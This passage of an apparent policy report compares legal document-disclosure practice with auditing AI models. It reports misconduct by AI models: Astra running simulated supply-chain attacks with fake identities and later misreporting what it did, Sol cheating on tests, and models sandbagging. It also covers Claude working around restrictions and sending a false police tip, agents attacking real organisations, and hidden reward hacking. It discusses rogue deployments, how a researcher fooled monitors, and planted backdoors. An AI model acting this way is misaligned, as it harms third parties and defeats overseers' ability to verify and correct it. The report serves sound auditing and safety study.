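AI developers have much the same reasons as litigants to keep outsiders away from their records, so the courts' experience with disclosure is a useful guide. The courts' experience with sampling is less applicable. Lawyers sample a fixed set of documents to estimate how often a fairly common mistake occurs, and a party can usually hand over a missed document later. An AI auditor may be looking for a failure that occurs once in a million uses, under conditions nobody has listed, and some of the damage may be permanent.

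### What the two settings share

Like a producing party, an AI developer knows far more than its examiners and benefits if they find nothing wrong. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". Most outside assessments rely on public information, which rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether the company played down a bad result. When developers share more, they usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings. Uber and Teva wanted some of the same control over how their searches were tested, but a judge had authority over each of them.

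Disclosure has drawbacks in both settings, and some secrecy is legitimate. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety should stay confidential and that only experts can interpret them. Confidentiality is a harder problem for an AI developer. A litigant can remove the privileged documents from a seed set and show its opponent the rest, but a developer's training methods may be both its most valuable trade secret and the thing the auditor most needs to examine.

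### A model has no null set

A lawyer can number the documents in a null set, give each one the same chance of selection and, if the sample is worrying enough, read them all. An auditor of an AI model has no such list, because the situations the model will face include every message that users will write and, if it works as an agent that carries out tasks with software tools, every file and website it will open. The auditor has to guess what these will be before drawing a sample.

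An auditor of an AI agent also may not know which failures to look for. In a document search, the requesting party mostly worries about one kind of error, a responsive document left out. An agent might delete a database, leak a password or install malicious software, and its next failure may be a kind nobody has seen.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, treat this as a version of the old statistical problem of estimating how likely the next animal in a forest is to belong to a new species, after a naturalist has recorded hundreds. Their algorithm calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a new type of failure, based on the rate at which new types have turned up. Testers can check the limit after every session and stop once it is low enough. Ordinary confidence limits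 don't allow this, because a tester who keeps checking may stop at a result that looks good only by luck.

Li and colleagues tried the algorithm on records of real coding sessions, which contained 538 types of failure. It needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new type was below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, and the limit treats trivial and catastrophic new failures alike. The guarantee also holds only if the test sessions match real use or differ from it in a known way.

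A developer can get closer to a real collection by reusing old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then predicted how often the new model would misbehave after release. The predictions were generally within a factor of five of the real rate. But one misbehaviour, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common as predicted. The main cause seems to have been a mismatch between the test software and the real service.

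Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. This is encouraging for outsiders, although old ChatGPT conversations may be a poorer guide to other companies' models or to agents.

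### Experts may disagree about what is safe

Document reviewers often disagree too. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, asked whether such inconsistency is a difference of opinion or human error. Better instructions or a second reading can correct an error, and a judge can settle a real difference of opinion between lawyers about what a request covers.

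Nobody has that authority over what counts as a safe answer from an AI model. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had the same instructions, but their agreement was only 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage. Interviews suggested that they applied different clinical philosophies. One put safety first, another gave more weight to keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to cultural background. An average of their scores might not reflect any of these views.

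Three psychiatrists are a small group, and some behaviour is easier to judge than how firmly an AI should have urged a suicidal user to seek help. One example is whether an AI agent pressed a dangerous button. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two people labelled about 200 outputs from AI agents that operate phones and agreed about 85% of the time.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose an auditor runs n tests and the model passes them all. If the tests are independent and each has the same chance p of a failure, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence, the auditor sets the chance of a clean run to 5%:

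(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the auditor would see a clean run less than 5% of the time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures per billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
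| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use answer billions of queries a day. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million would mean thousands of failures a day. Lawyers checking a document search rarely need to measure failure rates this low, since a search can pass if it finds 75% of the relevant documents.

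*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the calculation to AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A model that passes all 520 could still fail as often as once in 174 prompts. If its true failure rate were one in 1,000, it would have a 59% chance of passing them all.

Even these figures are optimistic if the tests are not independent. Test writers often produce many versions of one prompt, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Under Kaur's rough correction, 520 prompts in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, count as only about 150 independent prompts. This raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.6% to about 2%. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run only one independent test.

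The tests must also resemble real use. A model could pass three million tests in English and fail every time in another language. Kaur notes that a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate after release unless the auditor can assume some link between the tests and real use.

Someone also has to recognise the failures. Few auditors could have people read three million outputs, so an auditor may use another AI model as a grader. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the auditor needs twice as many clean tests for the same assurance. Li and colleagues correct for such mistakes by having people check some of the grader's decisions. In one experiment, this reduced human labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised test sessions from 3,045 to 8,943.

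Finally, the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A document doesn't change when a lawyer samples it, and neither does the software that rejected it. A capable model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and Williams and colleagues found that one model could identify standard tests almost every time. An auditor of an AI system may therefore have to hide from the model that it is being tested, whereas in the *Broiler Chicken* test the producing party only had to hide each document's source from the lawyer who labelled it.

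### The same limit in aircraft software

Two papers from 1993 explain what this limit means for software that people's lives depend on. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Testers who ran 10,000 copies around the clock would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Confirming even a rate of one failure per 100 million hours would take more than 100 million hours of testing.

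Butler and Finelli also rejected multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards, a shortcut that AI developers may find tempting. Two safeguards that each miss one dangerous request in a thousand will both miss only one in a million if they fail independently. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together much more often than independence would predict. Showing that two safeguards are independent at such low rates would take as much testing as measuring their combined failure rate directly.

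AI developers can speed up testing more easily than aircraft engineers, because they can run many copies of a chatbot at once. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can confirm very low failure rates when tests run much faster than real use. Three million tests would be a large but feasible job, given that Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations. Three billion would be far harder, especially for agents whose tasks take hours.

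Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They reasoned that if a reasonable observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the observer should believe there is only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing.

Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether a good development process could make up for the lack of test evidence, which is what a process audit would need to show. If a company has used the same method to build n systems and all of them met their reliability target, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance that the next one will too at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Combining a good record with clean tests gives more confidence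 than either alone, but they did not expect a dramatic improvement.

Regulators still had to make decisions. Because no method could reliably confirm a numerical failure rate for airliner software, certifiers did not require one and instead gave guidelines on good practice and documentation. This was close to a process audit, and Littlewood and Strigini thought it fell far short of the assurance needed. British nuclear guidelines did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they also had to rely on separate safety mechanisms. The problem has persisted. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

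### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

Auditors can learn more from each test by attacking the model's likely weak points. Kaur gives an illustrative example in which an expert attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Auditors would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure to get the same evidence if a dangerous model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model failed on one in 2,000.

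But if the attack also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of only 1.5. The auditor therefore has to know how often the attack works on both dangerous and acceptable models, and Kaur says developers almost never report even the rate for models known to be dangerous. Targeted checks had a similar limit in *Valsartan*, where hand-picked documents could not show how much the software had missed.

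Auditors can also extrapolate from test results to estimate risks in wider use. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a dangerous answer, even if the model usually refused. They then fitted a trend to the ten riskiest prompts and extended it to a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts could warn developers of failures that have not yet appeared. But the method assumes that the test prompts resemble those in real use. Butler and Finelli also warned that a model of failures can be accurate at moderate rates and still be wrong about very rare ones.

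### Some harms cannot be undone

A court can often repair a bad search by ordering a new one. A developer can also correct many faults after release, but it can't undo a death or recall a model whose parameters other people have downloaded. Williams and colleagues warn that even a test can cause harm, because an unreleased agent allowed to act on live systems could leak the information or do the damage that testers are trying to predict. Lawyers run no comparable risk when they check a search by reading a sample of the null set.

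The amount of testing should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Before approving release, this regulator needs evidence that shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model fails 1% of tests and a safe one half as many, 915 clean tests are enough. If the unsafe model fails one test in 10,000 and the safe one still half as many, the regulator needs 92,097. Judges reason similarly, but less precisely, when they weigh the burden of a document search against the stakes of a case.

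### Who would notice a gap?

Many of the faults in the court cases, including those in United's and Apple's productions, came to light because an opponent had a reason to look for them. These opponents knew what their cases were about, had money at stake and could take a complaint to a judge.

Most AI audits have no such opponent. Brundage and colleagues observe that the people most affected by AI systems have little ability to scrutinise or contest the results. Users notice failures after release, and researchers and journalists publicise some of them. But each user sees only a few conversations, and someone harmed by a decision may not know that a model was involved.

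An independent auditor can fill some of this gap, but it acts more like a special master than an opponent, and it may be less independent than a special master if the developer chooses and pays it. Being neutral also does not give an auditor the knowledge that helped requesting parties. The FTC could tell that Uber's production looked small, but an auditor with a clean report on a new model may not know how many failures to expect. In the court record, the antitrust agencies come closest to representing the public.

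## What can tests of a model's behaviour establish?

A test can prove that a model can do something dangerous, or that it misbehaved in a particular situation. A clean result proves much less, because the testers may have chosen the wrong situation, set the model up badly or used a test that the model recognised. Outside testers still found serious faults in leading models in 2026, including some that a developer's own tests had not revealed.

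### How AISI tested GPT-6 Astra

Testers run two main kinds of test. In a capability test, they measure what a model can do at its best, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network. In an alignment test, they check whether it does things that its user and developer don't want.

The UK government says its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading AI systems before and after release. In 2026, AISI ran an alignment test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The results appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards.

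AISI tested whether Astra would attempt a supply-chain attack, which tries to compromise software that other programs rely on. AI models had already carried out such attacks on real open-source projects. The testers gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available. But Astra could not reach any real network, and other language models simulated the computers by writing a reply to each of its commands.

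In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra acted maliciously against targets outside the exercise. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project, created fake identities to deceive the developers, and first made useful contributions to win their trust. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, Astra still misbehaved in 2 of 500 runs.

AISI could also read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In a group of runs especially likely to go wrong, Astra always considered what the exercise allowed, so it had not simply overlooked the limits. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

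A second AISI test of Astra gave a much more reassuring result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which places a model as a coding assistant inside an AI company and checks whether it sabotages safety research. The paper reports no confirmed sabotage by four earlier models, and AISI found none by Astra. An auditor who had run only this test would have had no warning of the supply-chain attacks.

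### Drawing out a model's full ability

Capability tests need an extra step, called elicitation, in which testers try to get the model's best performance. They choose its tools, write its instructions and decide how much computing it may use. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing changed both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the field seemed to be advancing.

When the nonprofit research group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding tool (METR, 2026). Without such help, outsiders may underestimate a model because they don't know how to use it well.

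METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR summarises such results with a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time t that a person needs for a task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

The number β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "time horizon". When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. A model with a horizon of 11 hours therefore completes about half of the tasks that would take a person 11 hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work for 11 hours without stopping. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives figures for models since 2019, so METR can compare a new model with its predecessors.

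OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to grade because METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. METR doesn't consider its test reliable at that length.

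Neither figure is a good measure of Sol's ability, because exploiting a loophole doesn't show whether a model could have done the task properly. For an auditor who wants to know whether people can trust the model with unsupervised work, the cheating may be the more important finding. AISI also found cheating in all of its own tests of hacking ability, so METR's tasks were not unusually easy to cheat on.

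If a model completes a task honestly in a capability test, it can do at least that much. If it fails, it may still be able to do the task, because the cause may be poor tools, too little computing power or sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. OpenAI found that when testers told Astra to sandbag, it could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI did not report that Astra had sandbagged unprompted, but the result weakens any argument that a model is safe because it failed a test.

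### Time, and control over the findings

Outside testers often work quickly. Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI systems, had three days with a nearly finished version of Astra and could read large amounts of its chain of thought on only two of those days. Apollo could not read Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's reasoning with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

Testers may also need the developer's approval before they publish their findings, which gives the developer some control over what they report. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account of the Sol test because METR had received sensitive information.

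METR had more freedom in a pilot project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies had no right to approve the final publication. But each company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information, and could remove or anonymise details about itself. METR disclosed a removal only if it thought the removed material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

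METR is unusually frank about how depending on companies' goodwill affected what it published. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and the omissions may not have affected them. But readers still have to trust its judgement about what mattered, as Teva's opponents would have had to trust Teva's private test of its own search.

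### Do bad results stop a release?

In at least one case, tests of a model's behaviour have found problems that led a developer to cancel a release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026), the tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, so the decision came late and presumably cost the company money.

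OpenAI ran these tests itself, however. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the concerns to researchers who raised them during internal testing. The episode is good evidence that alignment tests can find faults serious enough to change a company's plans, but weaker evidence that an outsider could have forced the same decision. OpenAI released the earlier GPT-6 Astra with AISI's findings about supply-chain attacks in its system card.

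OpenAI had reasons to think Astra was an improvement. In one of its tests, models faced extremely difficult hacking problems and could cheat by attacking a neighbouring system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. But AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than previous OpenAI models.

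Both results can be correct, because the two tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, and what Astra learned may have carried over to one situation better than to the other. OpenAI warns that its result of zero does not establish how Astra would behave elsewhere. AISI tried a situation that OpenAI had not, much as an opponent in a lawsuit looks where the party handing over the evidence did not.

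### The same model, different scores

The setup can matter as much as the model. Each row of the table compares results for one model under two arrangements.

| Model and test | One arrangement | Another arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's coding tasks | Cheating counts as failure: 11.3 hours | Cheating counts as success: over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, AISI's hacking exercise | No mention of internet access: 12% of runs malicious | Internet access explicitly ruled out: 0.4% |
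| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's data-labelling task | No warning about harm: false labels in 0.17% of runs | Prompt explains the harm: 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's workplace tasks | No policy on asking for approval: 18.8% of outcomes bad | With the policy: 8.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Standard setup: 70.3% | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models: 100% |

The last row comes from a reasoning test that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A reader who saw only the lower score might conclude that the model still lacked the ability to solve many of the test's problems, when the obstacle was partly the software around it.

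The right test setup depends on what the auditor wants to know. OpenAI gives its workplace agents the approval policy by default, so the 8.0% is a better guide to how Sol would behave with ordinary users, while the 18.8% better indicates what could happen if another company built a product on Sol without the policy. An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could become should use the setup that brings out its full capabilities, since criminals would do the same.

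The number of attempts also matters. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, hid malicious instructions in material that Astra had to read, such as code and web pages. When attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario, their estimated success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% against Sol. OpenAI's own automated attacks on Astra succeeded 0.21% of the time, but that figure is for single attempts. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would grow to about 3% over 15 attempts. The remaining gap between 3% and 8.5% probably reflects differences between the attacks.

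An auditor can make a report much more useful by stating the instructions, tools, computing limit and number of attempts beside each score. Recall figures in document review need similar labels.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. A model that can tell the difference when asked may not think about it otherwise, so testers now also count how often models mention in their chains of thought that they might be in a test.

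Models now express awareness of being tested at rates high enough to affect what a test proves. Apollo found that Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at its highest setting. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to mention testing, which may account for part of that rise.

The rate was lower when OpenAI used realistic material. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra and Sol each complete the final step in a simulated workspace. Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% for the several models that did the original work. OpenAI also showed Sol a real and a simulated version of a task and asked it to pick the real one. Sol chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time, compared with the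 50% expected from guessing.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual because it thinks someone is watching, or more carelessly because it thinks nothing is real. AISI's supply-chain test has the second problem, because Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they are fake, the 12% is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones.

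Models can be wrong about whether a situation is real, so a model that behaves badly only when it believes nothing is real can still do damage. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

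Good test results are weaker evidence when a model is aware of being tested, as Apollo's results show. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause, and Astra produced none. By the rule of three, those 20,000 runs would ordinarily put the failure rate below about 0.015%. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour gave little evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra's awareness of being tested was high and the testing period was short.

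OpenAI tried to correct for awareness of being tested by excluding every task in which either model mentioned it. Across all tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. In the remaining tasks it received about 57% fewer, so stated awareness doesn't seem to explain Astra's better result. The correction can't exclude tasks in which a model recognised the test but didn't mention it. OpenAI's monitor also judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, where Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things. Some of the drop in flags may therefore be because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

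More realistic tests would help, but they can be dangerous. In July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents live internet access and disabled some safety filters to measure their full ability. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

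AISI's simulated test of Astra avoided this risk, but the simulation had inaccuracies that the model could detect. Testers have no complete solution to this trade-off, but a partial one is to keep the real environment and add stronger barriers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person.

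### What deeper access adds

An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies has black-box access. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest developer can give a classifier (software that sorts inputs into categories) a secret trigger that nobody with realistic computing power can find by queries alone. A black-box auditor therefore can't promise to find every planted flaw by asking enough questions. The theorem covers only deliberate sabotage of classifiers, so it doesn't show that ordinary faults in chatbots are undetectable.

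Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to see more than a model's outputs. With white-box access, auditors can examine a model's parameters and its internal activity as it processes text. They can then calculate which inputs are most likely to cause a failure, whereas black-box testers have to search by trial and error. They can also retrain a copy of the model to see whether a dangerous ability is gone or only suppressed. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and internal test results, which is largely what this report calls a process audit.

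By 2026, leading testers often had a level of access in between. The four companies in METR's pilot gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored those models. For a separate review, METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

The private information let METR reach a conclusion that it could not easily have established from the models' replies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that, because of its design, each company's best model could do long chains of step-by-step reasoning only by writing them down. A monitor that read the chain of thought was therefore likely to see any complicated plan.

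METR used this evidence to judge whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR says its access let it draw a conclusion about what the agents could not do with fewer caveats than earlier projects had needed. It expected this conclusion to become outdated soon because the agents were improving quickly.

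The evidence from models' written reasoning was already weakening by September. Astra could do much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, and AISI's tests suggested that the length of the tasks it could complete this way might have grown about tenfold. Astra could also control what it wrote in its chain of thought better than Sol could. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary text, but warned that if the trend continued, it would soon be much less confident that its current monitors could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

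Interpretability research, which aims to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity regardless of what the model writes, could provide another source of evidence. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into readable text is becoming practical. Anthropic already bases some of its product monitors on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

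These tools are therefore most useful to auditors for generating leads. If a model's internal activity suggests that it recognises a test or is concealing something, the auditor can design a new test to check. A result that shows no problem proves little until someone has measured how often the tool misses real ones, and outsiders can do that only if they can run the tool on models with known faults.

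### Monitoring after release

A developer can keep collecting evidence while people use a model. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's external use that involves tools, such as running code or browsing websites. Its monitor reads the instructions, the chain of thought, the actions and their results. Actions alone are often enough to reveal highly destructive behaviour, but they may not show whether poor work was deliberate or an honest mistake.

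Logs can expose behaviour that nobody thought to test for. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

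These actions came from tests and internal work, not from customers, but they show that a failure can take a long time to discover. Monitoring limits harm only if someone acts on the evidence in time. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. *Fortune* reported in October that the police objected to the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

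Monitors can also fail. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. Playing a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the notes in which the researcher planned the attacks. METR therefore thought that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat, because those models had to write out complicated plans. This conclusion depends on models continuing to need written reasoning.

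A log also gives auditors a fixed collection of cases to sample at random, which they lack before release. The cases that a monitor did not flag are like a null set, and reviewers can sample them to estimate how many problems the monitor missed. This is difficult because serious problems are rare. Suppose a monitor flags 34 serious cases among 54,218 tasks, the number it flagged for Astra in OpenAI's simulation, and all 34 are genuine. Reviewers then read 2,401 of the unflagged tasks, the lawyers' usual sample, and find no serious cases. At 95% confidence, there could still be as many as 68 serious cases among the unflagged tasks, so the monitor's recall could be as low as 33%.

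To show that the monitor had caught at least 90% of serious cases, the reviewers would have to read more than half of the unflagged tasks without finding a serious case among them. They could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from tasks with warning signs, such as repeated attempts to open a file after a refusal. An outside auditor would also need permission to read private conversations, and a way to confirm that the developer had kept all of them.

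## What can an examination of the training process establish?

Training records can show what a developer rewarded, which data it used and what its staff did when something went wrong. They can also explain a puzzling test result or reveal that a monitor is less reliable than it looks. They are a poor guide to what the finished model can do. An auditor who relies on them needs to know they are accurate, and researchers have so far demonstrated ways to check this only on fairly small models.

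### What is there to examine?

An auditor could ask a developer for at least five kinds of record.

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Data sources and filters | Where the training text came from, what the developer removed, and whether other AI models wrote any of it |
| Reward design | Which behaviour earned a high score, and how much of the model's work the grader could see |
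| Training logs | When a behaviour became more common, and what had changed just before |
| Incident records | What went wrong, how long staff took to notice, and what they did about it |
| Approvals | Who knew about a problem and decided to go ahead |

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) gives a practical reason to start with the data. If auditors know that a model was trained on texts about exploiting software flaws, they know to test its hacking ability thoroughly. Without that information, they have to guess which of many possible dangers to test for in the limited time they have.

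A reward design takes more interpretation. In reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which graders score a model's attempts at tasks, a reward can encourage behavior the developer did not intend. For example, a score for passing software tests also rewards a model that rewrites the tests. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that qualitative arguments currently dominate the discussion. An auditor who reads a reward design today can therefore say what it might encourage, but can seldom say how strongly.

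Developers can sign some of these records electronically. The records listed in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) cover the data and how the developer sampled it, the training code, software environment, main settings, hardware and logs. The developer computes a short code, called a digest, that changes if anyone alters the finished model's file, and signs a statement tying the records to that digest. A customer can then confirm that the records belong to the exact model they downloaded.

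The signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement was true. A lawyer's signature under Rule 26(g) has the same weakness, although a judge can punish a lawyer who signs without a reasonable inquiry.

Incident records and approvals are harder to standardise because they depend on people writing things down, but they can establish facts that no test of a model could. An incident log would show, for instance, how much of the two-month delay over Claude's false police tip was due to slow detection and how much to slow reporting. A record of approvals would show whether a researcher's warning reached the person who decided on a release. The antitrust agencies similarly require the names of people who can testify about a document search.

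### Google's misplaced penalty

A recent mistake at Google shows what a process audit might find. Models in reinforcement learning often discover shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers try to discourage this with penalties. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning as well as its work.

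The figures come from Google's safety report on the model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

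Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that the number rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features. The percentages then give these totals:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Taken silently | 112 | 459 |

The number of shortcuts the model did not mention would have roughly quadrupled, while the number it did mention would have fallen by only about 10%. Hacking-related words fell by 61%. This drop can be larger because a model can mention a shortcut while using fewer of the words that a search would pick up.

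An auditor with only the outputs could have reached different conclusions depending on which outputs they examined. An auditor who searched the reasoning for talk of shortcuts would have seen it fall by more than half and might well have credited Google with an improvement. One who inspected only the finished work could have noticed that hacking was getting worse, provided there was a reliable way to recognise it without the model's own account. Someone who did both would have seen that the two trends conflicted.

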